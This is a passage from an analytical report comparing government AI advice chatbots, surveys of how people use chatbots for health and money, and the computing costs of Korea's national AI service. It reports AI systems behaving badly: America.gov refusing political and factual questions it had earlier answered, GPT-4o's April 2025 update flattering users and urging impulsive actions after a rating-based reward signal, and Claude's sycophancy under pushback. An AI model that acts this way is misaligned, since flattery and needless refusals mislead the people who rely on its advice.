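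The Government Digital Service (GDS) has acknowledged these limits. In August 2026, three months after the launch, its *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the chatbot experimental. New users see three screens that explain its scope, its mistakes and its use of their data. Users had told GDS that the chatbot seemed more capable than they expected from a government service, which may make them less inclined to check its answers.

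### America.gov

The American government opened its own chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that America.gov answers questions about federal benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility, and that users can speak to it or upload a PDF. The chatbot draws on about 29,000 official websites and runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. Changes to government websites reach it immediately, according to Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, cited in FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*. Users don't need an account, so it is easier to access than GOV.UK Chat, which requires an app and a login.

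For now, America.gov only provides information. Gebbia plans to let people complete procedures on the site from 2027, for example by submitting documents to change their name after marriage. Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* lists Medicare enrolment, passport applications and federal jobs among the planned functions. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Launches America.gov Federal Services Portal* (2026) gives an earlier date of late 2026 for Medicare and passport renewals. An executive order that President Trump signed at the launch requires federal agencies to connect any online public service that reaches more than 100,000 users in a 12-month period. Tax filing and sensitive national-security services are exempt. Agencies will keep their own records, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*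 (2026), so the site should not become a central file on every citizen.

For Blaze News' *Taxes, licenses, benefits* (2026), a reporter tried common requests a week after the launch. The chatbot gave the tax deadline and linked to free filing services, but it could not review a tax return or suggest what to include in one. It produced a useful checklist for a driving licence, but could not confirm which states ask for a Social Security number at renewal. This is a large gap for a federal chatbot because states issue driving and marriage licences and run unemployment benefits, so many everyday questions depend on state rules.

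### Why America.gov stopped answering some questions

The US government chatbot that President Trump unveiled contradicted some of his claims on its first day. Citing official sources, it said that Americans pay for import tariffs and that consumer prices were not falling, Cameron reported in the New York Times (*Trump launches government chatbot that contradicts some of his claims*). It also confirmed that Trump had lost the 2020 election, but it avoided some questions that it classed as political.

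Trump's chatbot soon began to avoid more questions. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, found that it clearly answered a question about grocery prices on Tuesday morning but refused to answer it that afternoon. By the evening, it was answering such questions again. On Wednesday morning, Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, asked who had won the 2020 election. The chatbot refused to provide "political commentary", but it gave a colleague in Arkansas the correct result. By the time her article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers like those of the first day.

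Reporters also got different answers about inflation that Wednesday. CNN's Daniel Dale found that the chatbot would no longer say whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history, according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026). The news agency AFP asked a similar question the same day and got a plain "No", according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The chatbot stopped correcting Trump only for some questions and some users, some of the time, so the common summary that it stopped after one day is too simple.

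Screenshots and several independent reporters establish that much, but nobody outside the government knows the cause. The White House said it would keep updating America.gov to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources", but did not confirm or deny that the chatbot's instructions had changed. The General Services Administration, one of the two agencies that run the site, did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the chatbot's guardrails. Raw Story's headline and The New Republic's, *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies*, state as fact that the administration reprogrammed the chatbot, but both articles say only that it appears to have done so.

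Part of it could have innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that questions about elections may fall so close to the model's threshold for what is too political that chance determines whether it answers or refuses. Gemini and Grok may also have different thresholds. The site can also store a response and reuse it for up to two hours, so a single refusal could reach everyone who typed the same words during that time, though this would not explain why the first refusal occurred.

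Chance also does not easily explain the range of subjects refused. The New Republic collected questions on election fraud, Medicaid, household incomes and deaths from cuts to foreign aid, all of which the chatbot had answered on Tuesday and declined on Wednesday in nearly identical words. A new or stricter instruction would explain that range, and also the patchiness if the operators later withdrew the instruction or applied it to only part of the system. A deliberate change is therefore the more likely explanation, but this is still an inference. Even if somebody changed the instructions, the motive could have been to keep a public service out of politics rather than to protect the president. A published record of changes to the chatbot's instructions would show whether somebody changed them, but not why.

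Whatever the cause, America.gov gave different answers to the same question depending on the hour and the user. On Tuesday, a user asked how many people would lose Medicaid and other support under Trump's budget law, and the chatbot gave an official estimate that 10.4 million would lose health insurance by 2034. On Wednesday, it declined to estimate how legislation would change Medicaid. Someone worried about losing their own cover might ask a similar question and have no way of knowing that the chatbot had given an estimate the day before.

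### South Korea's AI for All

South Korea plans to offer every citizen a free AI service without usage limits through its AI for All programme. The services are meant to go well beyond providing information by combining a general-purpose chatbot with agents that connect to government systems. On 2 December 2026, the science ministry confirmed that they would launch on 15 December. They were then going through final reviews, according to The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15*.

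The Korea Times' *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* describes competing agents from three groups of companies. The group led by SK Telecom, a mobile operator, will offer an agent that makes phone calls for the user. KT, another mobile operator, will focus on finding public services and is looking into having its agent obtain official documents and submit applications. Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, has filed a trademark that covers financial advice, tax consultations, help with tax returns and bill payments. The government supplies computing power to all three.

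The services must run on models developed in South Korea, so SK Telecom will drop the foreign models from its existing assistant. That assistant has more than 10 million monthly users, or roughly one for every five people in the country. This gives the programme a large head start in reaching the whole population, which is its target. The rule makes the country less dependent on American companies. It also means that the advice can only be as good as the domestic models, and results for other countries' models are a poor guide to how the domestic ones will perform. Ariel and Laban's tests showed that the choice of model can make a large difference.

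Connecting an adviser to government systems could give it information about a person's circumstances that retrieval cannot. An agent with access to Lucy's tax record could find her second pension without asking her, but its mistakes could also do more harm.

Other organisations must also be willing to deal with an agent. Pickle, a private Korean agent that books transport and telephones companies for its users, gained more than 400,000 monthly users in just over 40 days, but the national railway blocked it from making reservations. AI agents disrupted customer service at the national health insurer by repeatedly asking for general information after staff had explained that they would speak only to the person concerned. All three mobile operators now restrict inquiries by agents, citing identity checks and personal data. Two of them, SK Telecom and KT, lead groups in the government's programme.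 An official link to government systems may spare the new agents some of these problems with public bodies, but it does not oblige banks or landlords to deal with them.

### Malta, the Philippines and New York

Malta gives people who complete a course in AI literacy free access to ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's paid subscription, instead of building its own adviser. ChatGPT is a far broader adviser than GOV.UK Chat, and the course at least addresses how people use it. Brief video lessons helped users in the Chinese trial by Li and colleagues, so a course could plausibly help too. But the number of people who finish it would measure interest in the offer, not the quality of the advice they then receive. The Philippines' approach is closer to Britain's. Its assistant, eGovAI, is linked to eGovPH, the government's app for public services.

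In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot on its MyCity website to answer questions from business owners, using Microsoft's AI software and more than 2,000 pages of official city information. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup, an American news site, found that the chatbot was saying landlords could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers and employers could take a share of their workers' tips, both of which are illegal in the city.

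The city left the chatbot online with stronger warnings, and Mayor Eric Adams defended it as a pilot that would improve. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it unusable and announced in January 2026 that he would shut it down to save money.

Like GOV.UK Chat, MyCity covered a limited subject, relied on official pages and warned users about errors, so these features alone don't make a chatbot dependable. Part of the difference in dependability comes from the underlying models, which have improved a great deal since 2023. The order of events also differed. GDS spent nearly three years testing and revising GOV.UK Chat before launching it, and published its accuracy figure. New York opened MyCity to everyone as a pilot, and journalists discovered some of its worst errors five months later.

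### Narrow and sourced, or general and open

The services differ mainly in what their answers draw on and in whether they act for the user.

| Service | Status in early December 2026 | Basis of its answers | Acts for the user? | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | Open in the GOV.UK app | GOV.UK guidance | No | 90% |
| America.gov | Open on the web | Federal government sources | Planned, mostly for 2027 | None known |
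| AI for All | Due on 15 December | General Korean models, with links to government systems | Planned | None known |
| Malta's ChatGPT Plus offer | Free after a course | General model and the web | For some tasks | None known for the scheme |
| MyCity chatbot | Mayor announced its closure in January | City pages for businesses | No | None known |

A narrow service is easier to check because an official page should support every correct answer. The closest comparable figures for general chatbots come from a test on the American midterm elections, a subject that also has official answers. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put real voters' questions to seven popular chatbots and AI search tools. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate in October, and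 5.9% of answers had errors that could make someone miss a deadline or a required step.

Those figures are close to GOV.UK Chat's 10%, but the two tests used different questions and defined errors differently, so they cannot show which design is better. The differences between products are more informative, with Claude giving wrong or outdated voting information in about one answer in three and ChatGPT in one in ten. Anthropic objected that part of the test had bypassed the ordinary Claude product and may have left out some safeguards, though the nonprofit found similar results when it compared the two ways of accessing Claude. GOV.UK Chat also runs on Claude models, so if both sets of results are roughly right, the documents and checks used with a model matter at least as much as which company made it.

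A narrow design leaves many questions unanswered. GOV.UK Chat can explain the Winter Fuel Payment to Lucy, but it cannot help her decide whether to spend savings on insulation or how to talk to her husband about moving to a smaller house. A person who gets three refusals about inheritance tax can then ask a general chatbot the same question. The government's error figures would not include that chatbot's answer, even though the refusals led the person to ask it. An operator would have to find out what people do after a refusal to know whether its caution protects them.

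A general adviser such as the Korean one avoids most of those refusals, but its operator will find it much harder to measure how often the adviser is wrong, because no official page gives the right answer to a question about insulation or a marriage. The operator would need separate tests for health, money, law and each of the other subjects, and further tests of the actions the adviser's agents take.

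Even the British figure is incomplete. GDS gives one average for all topics, although LITRG's experience suggests that answers about tax may be worse than the rest, and it does not say how many of the flawed answers could have caused serious harm. After the soft launch, GDS reported the same level of performance as in the pilot but published no new number. For the app pilot, it reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope. Even if none had contained a serious error, the review would have shown only that such errors occur in fewer than about 1 answer in 450. At the 50,000 questions a day that the government hopes to take from its call centres, a rate just below that limit would mean about 110 serious errors a day.

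## What surveys and usage records show about everyday AI advice

While governments were still testing their chatbots, people had begun asking commercial ones about symptoms, debts and marriages. More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). No government planned this, and nobody had to show that the advice was dependable before it reached the public. Surveys and the companies' own records give some idea of how people use these chatbots.

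### How many Americans ask chatbots about health

The best surveys are American and concern health. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 people in June 2026 and found that 34% of American adults use chatbots for health (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). Pew first asked everyone whether they ever use a chatbot, and 51% said yes. It then asked only those people whether they "ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following health and medical reasons", and listed eight (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). The 34% is the share of all adults who chose at least one reason.

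Surveys that asked different questions have found lower figures. Pew found 22% eight months earlier, when it asked about getting health information from chatbots "at least sometimes", as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*. The polling company Gallup and West Health, a group of nonprofits concerned with ageing and the cost of care, found 25% in late 2025. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) gives no time limit for that figure, but AP's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) reports it as use in the past 30 days. The health research organisation KFF (2026) asked about the past year and found 32%.

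| Survey | Dates | Adults surveyed | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, reported by Fierce Healthcare | 20–26 October 2025 | 5,111 | Getting health information from AI chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |
| West Health and Gallup | 27 October–22 December 2025 | 5,660 | Using an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice in the past 30 days | 25% |
| KFF | 24 February–2 March 2026 | 1,343 | Seeking physical or mental health information or advice from AI in the past year | 32% |
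| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever using chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

The 12-point rise over eight months in the last column partly reflects differences in what the surveys asked. KFF would count someone who had asked a chatbot about a single rash six months earlier, but Gallup would not, and that person might well tell Pew that they don't get health information this way even "sometimes". People shown a list of eight reasons also remember uses they would otherwise forget. Some of the rise is probably real, but Pew's figure for chatbot use of any kind rose only from 49% to 51% between February and June 2026, which is within the margin of error.

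Chatbot use has clearly grown since August 2024, when 33% of adults said they had ever used one. In 2026, people were asked whether they "ever use" one now, which is a stricter question, so comparing the two figures probably understates the growth.

All these surveys may also miss people who get AI advice without thinking of it as AI advice. In the Gallup survey, 55% of those who used AI for health had used the summaries built into web searches, and 61% had used a chatbot like ChatGPT (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*). KFF found that 68% of adults had looked up health information with a search engine in the past year, and many of them must have read an AI summary.

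People most often told Pew that they wanted health information quickly (28% of all adults) or wanted to find out what was causing their symptoms (25%). Fifteen percent, or roughly 40 million Americans, use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor. Participants in the Oxford trial did no better at this task with a chatbot than without one.

Half the population does not use chatbots, and older people use them least. Among Americans, 17% of those aged 65 or over use them for health, compared with 44% of those under 30. Lucy, who is in her seventies, would be unusual if she asked a chatbot about her heating payment. This age pattern may be changing, since NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that use grew most among adults aged 45 and older.

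Pew found that upper-income adults are more likely than lower-income adults to use chatbots for health (48% versus 28%). But poorer users are much more likely to say they turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit. In the Gallup survey, 32% of users from households earning less than $24,000 a year gave this reason, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. KFF also found that 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000 gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. Wrong advice is more dangerous for these people because they are less likely to see a doctor who might correct it.

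### Skipped visits

Most people who use AI for health still see doctors. Gallup found that 59% of recent users had researched a question with AI before seeing a doctor and 56% had done so afterwards. Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old Texan, told AP that she usually asks ChatGPT about a symptom before booking an appointment.

Gallup asked people whether, in the past 30 days, AI advice had led them not to see "a healthcare provider you otherwise would have seen", and 14% of recent users said yes. West Health and Gallup estimated that this represents 14 million American adults.

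The 14 million figure does not follow from the other numbers in the release. West Health equates the 25% who use AI for health with 66 million people, and 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* gives a sample of 2,407 for the question, which would be 43% of the 5,660 people surveyed. The projection therefore probably rests on a broader group than the 25%, perhaps one that includes people who only read AI summaries in search results. Without an explanation from the pollsters, a safer estimate for the 30 days covered by the question is between 9 and 14 million.

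KFF asked a different question and got a much larger figure. Among people who had used AI for advice on their physical health, 42%, or about one American adult in eight, had not followed up with a doctor. Many of them may have asked about a cold or a diet and never intended to see a doctor, so 42% is not the share who skipped a visit. Among those who had used AI for mental health advice, 58% had not followed up with a professional.

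### Trust and unsafe advice

Only 4% of recent users in the Gallup survey strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information. About a third trusted it to some degree, a third distrusted it, and a third did neither. In KFF's survey, 69% of those who had used AI for physical health trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount". Much of the gap is probably because Gallup offered a neutral option, and many who chose it might have answered "a fair amount" in KFF's survey.

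If the same people answered both of Gallup's questions, at least 10% of recent users skipped a visit because of advice they did not strongly trust. An operator therefore can't assume that a warning about errors will stop people from relying on the answers.

Gallup also found that 11% of recent users believed AI had recommended something unsafe in the past 30 days. A figure like this is sometimes the only one on harm from a survey of the general population, but it measures what users believed rather than how often AI was wrong. It leaves out people who did not notice unsafe advice and includes people who mistook sound advice for unsafe advice. It is also a share of users rather than of answers, and each user may have asked dozens of questions.

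Money is the only other subject with a comparable survey. El Issa and Renter, in *Data*, a report for the personal finance company NerdWallet, found that 26% of Americans had asked a chatbot about their finances. Of those who had acted on the advice, 39% said it had helped their finances and 29% said it had hurt them. These figures are rough, because only 496 respondents had asked a chatbot about money and NerdWallet earns money from financial firms that advertise on its site. Most people also can't tell whether a loss came from bad advice or a falling market.

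### What people ask ChatGPT and Claude

Company records avoid the problem of faulty memory because they contain what people typed. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. Software removed personal details, then a language model classified each message, using up to ten earlier ones as context. No researcher read any of the messages. To check the method, the team compared the model's labels with human labels on a public set of conversations from another chatbot.

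By this method, 49% of messages were "asking", meaning the user wanted information or advice. Another 40% were "doing", such as having ChatGPT write an email, and 11% only expressed something. "Asking" is broad, though, and includes questions such as who was president after Lincoln.

The study's topic categories come closer to separating information from advice. "Seeking information" covers facts that are the same for everyone, and "practical guidance" covers help fitted to the user. Information rose from 14% to 24% of messages between mid-2024 and mid-2025, while writing fell from 36% to 24%. Guidance stayed at about 29%, but total traffic grew almost sixfold, so guidance messages rose from roughly 130 million to 760 million a day. More than a third of those were requests for tutoring or teaching, which few people would call advice. Only 1.9% of all messages concerned relationships and personal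 reflection.

OpenAI now updates these figures regularly, and its *Signals individual data* (2026), last updated in October, extends the series to September 2026. According to the method published with the first release, OpenAI classified 100,000 messages a month, gave the model the same instructions as in the 2025 study, and added a little random noise to protect privacy. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that "asking" was still the largest category outside work, and that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses.

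Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a narrower definition and found a much smaller share. The researchers sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A Claude model then picked out those in which people asked what they themselves should do, excluding requests for facts or general opinions. About 38,000 qualified, or 6%. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

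OpenAI would count Lucy's question "Does my pension affect my Winter Fuel Payment?" as asking, but Anthropic would leave it out of its 6%. Both would count "Should I opt out?" The first question can still lead directly to a decision, so 6% probably understates how often people rely on Claude when deciding what to do. OpenAI's 49% certainly overstates it for ChatGPT.

Anthropic also used a model to grade Claude's replies for sycophancy, which appeared in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they did not. Users pushed back most often about relationships, where Claude had only their side of the story. A test with one question and one reply would miss this pattern because it gives the user no chance to push back.

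### Health questions around the world

About one in four of ChatGPT's weekly users asks about healthcare each week, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). OpenAI says more than 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health or wellness each week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026).

Microsoft has published the most detail about the health questions people ask chatbots. Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Copilot, the company's chatbot, from January 2026. About 78% came from outside the United States. Software removed personal details from each conversation, a language model summarised it, and a classifier assigned it to one of 12 categories devised by clinicians. Clinicians who labelled a sample themselves broadly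 agreed with the classifier.

General health information made up 41% of the conversations. Nearly one in five concerned the symptoms, test results or conditions of the user or someone close to them. The true share of personal questions is probably higher, because a person who asks how a drug works has often just been prescribed it. In about one in seven of the conversations about symptoms or conditions, the user was asking on behalf of someone else, such as a child or an elderly parent. This makes advising harder, because the user may not know where the patient feels pain or what other medicines the patient takes.

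Questions about symptoms and emotional troubles became more common in the evening and at night, when most doctors' surgeries are closed. Advice to ring a doctor is less useful at midnight than at noon, and it may be unsafe if the problem cannot wait until morning.

Figures for single countries are scarcer. In India, nearly 35% of ChatGPT messages outside work seek practical guidance, according to SMEStreet's *OpenAI Signals Report Highlights AI Use Trends In India*, and people aged 18 to 34 send about 80% of all messages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of all active ChatGPT users write mainly in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Use has grown fastest in Africa and Asia since 2023. Most tests and trials of AI advice have been in English, so they provide little evidence about the quality of the answers that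 many of these people receive.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A change to one model can alter the advice that hundreds of millions of people receive. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it markedly more sycophantic. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the chatbot was praising almost any idea and supporting delusions. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

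OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last stage of training, developers score a model's trial answers with several "reward signals" and adjust the model to produce answers that score higher. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

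Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The company gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

The users' approval should have counted for less than it did, since people tend to prefer a flatterer, as Cheng and colleagues later found.

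OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 April and Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted about five days, at a time when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

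Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to stop a launch even when test scores are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, give more weight to testers' impressions, and announce even small changes along with their known limitations. These reforms are sensible, but tests for sycophancy won't catch other faults, and the next one may be something nobody has thought to measure.

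OpenAI also admitted that it had not made personal advice a primary focus of its safety work, because fewer people had used ChatGPT for it a year earlier.

### Was the advice right?

In Pew's June survey, 95% of people who use chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful. The same kind of evidence misled OpenAI, and someone who received a confidently worded wrong answer may go on believing for years that it helped. Logs have the same weakness because they contain the question and the reply but seldom what was really wrong with the patient. They also don't show whether a user who stops writing is cured, dissatisfied or in hospital.

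For example, some of the 9 to 14 million people who skipped a doctor's visit must have saved themselves a pointless trip, and 19% of users in the Gallup survey said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. Others may have needed care. If only 1% of the people who skipped a visit did, that would be 90,000 to 140,000 people in a month, but neither the survey nor the logs show whether the true figure is nearer 0.1% or 10%.

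It is just as hard to know what people would have done without the chatbot. Gallup's respondents had to guess, and someone already reluctant to see a doctor may blame or credit the AI for a decision they would have made anyway. In the Claude conversations, 22% of people mentioned other sources of support, such as family or professionals, but the rest may have had support they didn't mention.

Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead, and suggests interviewing people some time after they receive guidance. Interviews would show what people did next. Researchers would still need a comparison group, as in the randomised trials, to find out whether the guidance left people better off, and enough people in that group to detect rare harms.

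## Computing capacity, cost and reach

South Korea's published figures for AI for All, its free service for every citizen, give an estimate of what it takes to serve a whole population. In 2026 the government is providing the companies developing the service with 512 of Nvidia's B200 processors, about one for every 100,000 residents. It plans to rent about 2,000 in 2027, or one for every 26,000. The Korea Times' *Korean firms to unveil AI service developed under gov't project* puts the planned yearly budget at 250 billion won ($184 million), or about 4,800 won ($3.50) for each of 52 million people. One processor can serve many residents because it can answer many people at once, and most people are not asking anything at any given moment.

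### From questions to processors

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the load on a service depends on how many tokens it has to produce. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, starts from Nvidia's benchmark figure of about 10,000 tokens a second for one B200 running Llama 3.3, a medium-sized model. He then assumes that each user asks four questions a day, that an answer averages 500 tokens, and that demand at the busiest time is six times the daily average. The number of processors needed is

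processors = (people × questions × tokens × peak factor) ÷ (86,400 × tokens per second)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Each user needs 2,000 tokens a day, or about 0.14 a second at the peak. One processor can therefore serve about 72,000 daily users, and 256 can serve 18.4 million. By the same formula, the whole country would need only about 720.

Only the speed comes from a benchmark. Nam assumed the four questions, but the number is reasonable. The ChatGPT figures from Chatterji and colleagues imply about 2.6 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when the chatbot had between 500 and 900 million weekly users, or three to five messages a day per user.

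Answer length matters much more. The table applies the formula to all 52 million people and uses the monthly rent of 6.6 million won (about $4,900) per B200 given in Money Today's *[Exclusive] 'AI for All'* (2026). The first row uses Nam's assumptions. The token counts in the other rows, and the slower speed in the last, are invented to show how the result changes.

| Daily use per person | Tokens written | B200s needed | Rent per person per year |
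|---|---|---|---|
| Four short answers | 2,000 | 720 | 1,100 won ($0.80) |
| Four answers with long reasoning | 20,000 | 7,200 | 11,000 won ($8) |
| One task carried out by an agent | 100,000 | 36,000 | 55,000 won ($41) |
| Four answers with long reasoning, from a model ten times slower | 20,000 | 72,000 | 110,000 won ($81) |

The last row matters because some Korean companies are developing models with more than 500 billion parameters (the internal numbers a model learns in training), compared with 70 billion for Llama 3.3. Nam warns that models this large could serve far fewer users per processor. The drop need not be proportional to model size, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token.

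The figures in all four rows are probably too low, because they count only the text the model writes. The model also has to read the question, the earlier conversation and any documents the system has retrieved. An agent may reread much of its record at every step. A design like GOV.UK Chat's needs more computation because it also uses models to sort the question and check the draft.

### Doubts about the budget

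Korean critics mostly doubt that the money will last. An official at an AI company told Nam that the timetable looked feasible but nobody had explained how the service would cover its token costs. An opinion piece in the Korea JoongAng Daily argues that targeted advertising could fund websites, but chatbot conversations do not automatically earn enough to pay for the computing, and agents cost even more.

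The ministry says the budget is sufficient. Gong Jin-ho, who heads its AI policy planning division, said the 250 billion won includes rent for about 2,000 B200s, enough for around 10 million daily users, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. Money Today describes the 10 million as annual users, but Gong's quoted words refer to daily users.

The ministry has allowed one processor for every 5,000 of its 10 million daily users, or 2,000 in all, which is about 14 times as much computing per user as Nam did. At Nam's speed and peak load, each user could have about 29,000 tokens a day, more than the second row of the table requires. The ministry's answer is therefore credible for 10 million people who mostly ask questions. Serving all 52 million at the same ratio would take 10,400 processors, which would rent for about 820 billion won a year. That is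 nearly five times the ministry's planned rent of 170 billion won, though still only about $12 per person.

Capacity could be tighter in the first weeks. At the ministry's ratio of 5,000 users per processor, the 512 processors available this year would serve about 2.6 million people a day. Han and Shin (2026), in *Government to Invest 250 Billion Won in 'AI for All' Next Year*, report that each of the three groups is aiming for 5 million monthly users by the official launch in December. If they reached 15 million between them and more than about one in six used the service on the same day, demand would exceed that capacity. The companies would then have to add processors of their own, and the programme requires them to invest alongside the government.

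The rest of the 2027 plan is 10 billion won for each group's running costs and 50 billion won for connecting specialised agents. The plan may have changed since September. Parliament has now passed the budget, but SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대* reports that the ministry published only about two pages on it, and the article gives no separate figure for AI for All.

The companies may charge for advanced features or carry advertising to close any funding gap, as long as the essential functions stay free and unlimited, according to a July briefing reported in 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*. At the same briefing, ministry official Lee Jong-geun said that the performance users experience matters more than benchmark scores, and that user numbers may determine which services are good. From March 2027, the ministry will probably give more processors to the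 groups with more active users.

This is a reasonable way to share out scarce processors, but a poor measure of the quality of advice. Users' approval helped make ChatGPT flattering in April 2025, and a group that wanted more computing could get it by flattering users too.

### Quality, delay and price

A processor spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. Each fetch can serve many users at once, so an operator can lower the cost per token by processing more users' requests together, but each answer then arrives more slowly. Nam's calculation has 200 people sharing each processor, with each person receiving 50 tokens a second. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds, about as long as one from GOV.UK Chat, and 5,000 tokens of reasoning take 100 seconds.

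An operator can shorten the wait by putting fewer people on each processor, which costs more, or by using a smaller model, which tends to answer hard questions less well. Many operators try to avoid this choice by sorting questions by difficulty. KT, which leads one of the Korean groups, sends complex reasoning to strong models and everyday questions to light ones. KT says this and other measures cut token use by 16–20% (민, 2026, *KT ‘모두의 AI’ 12월 출시… AI 엮어 검색서 실행까지*).

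Sorting works only if the system can identify hard questions. "Does my pension affect my Winter Fuel Payment?" looks like an everyday question, and a light model could state the £35,000 rule. Lucy's case takes about ten steps, but the system cannot detect that until it has details of her income. A cautious operator would let the light model transfer a case to a larger model partway through the conversation, and would accept a smaller saving.

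Most people don't get the strongest models for the same economic reasons. Commercial developers charge $20 to $30 a month for their best models, according to TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’*, and they limit what free users can do. Of the 23 million Koreans who have used generative AI, 21 million use free, lower-tier versions. The 2027 budget is 25,000 won (about $18) a year for each of the 10 million expected daily users, which is less than one month of a $20 subscription. A high score for a company's best model is therefore weak evidence about the advice most people receive, and a government would have to test the models it serves, at the settings it can afford.

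Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, told the cabinet on 1 December that AI for All reaches 90% of the performance of the paid versions of global services, according to VOV's *Chính phủ Hàn Quốc chuẩn bị ra mắt AI miễn phí*. It is unclear what he meant by performance. If he meant accuracy, and a paid service answered 98% of questions correctly, AI for All would answer about 88% correctly and give about six times as many wrong answers. Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the Korean AI company 42Maru, was less confident in August, when he said in an interview for 김 (2026), in *[모두의 AI] 전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다…의미와 남은 과제는* that the domestic models were not yet good enough to compete with foreign ones.

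### What a token costs, and where the price is heading

At the Korean rent, a processor running at full capacity all month would generate a million tokens for about 250 won, or 19 cents. If demand peaks at six times the average, the processor is idle most of the time, and the cost rises to about 1,500 won ($1.13). A 500-token answer then costs less than one won, and an agent's task of 100,000 tokens costs about 150 won, or 11 cents. Operators can lower the average cost by using idle processors for work that can wait until night, such as summarising documents for the next day.

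Processors are becoming more expensive. According to the OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), the South Korean government is spending 1.46 trillion won on 13,000 processors in a programme it announced in July 2025, or about 112 million won each. For 2027 it has budgeted 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, or 385 million won each. A new processor must therefore do more than 3.4 times the work of an earlier one for computing to get cheaper.

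Better hardware may cut the purchase cost of computing somewhat, but by much less than tenfold. *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "모두의 AI, 산업 플랫폼으로"⋯KTX 예매 등 AI 에이전트 연계* (최, 2026) reports that the National IT Industry Promotion Agency counts 16,832 government processors of four types for 2027 and rates them together as equal to 23,688 B200s. If an older H200 counts as half a B200 and a B300 as one and a half, a Vera Rubin must count as about four.

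Better small models have made a bigger difference. In Ariel and Laban's tests, for example, OpenAI's cheaper models went from often offering comfort instead of help to rarely doing so. A government that can afford only a small model gets much better answers from it than it would have in 2024. Korean chipmakers also hope to lower the price. The head of FuriosaAI, one of these companies, wants domestic chips to produce 70–80% of the programme's tokens at an economical cost, but he gave no price.

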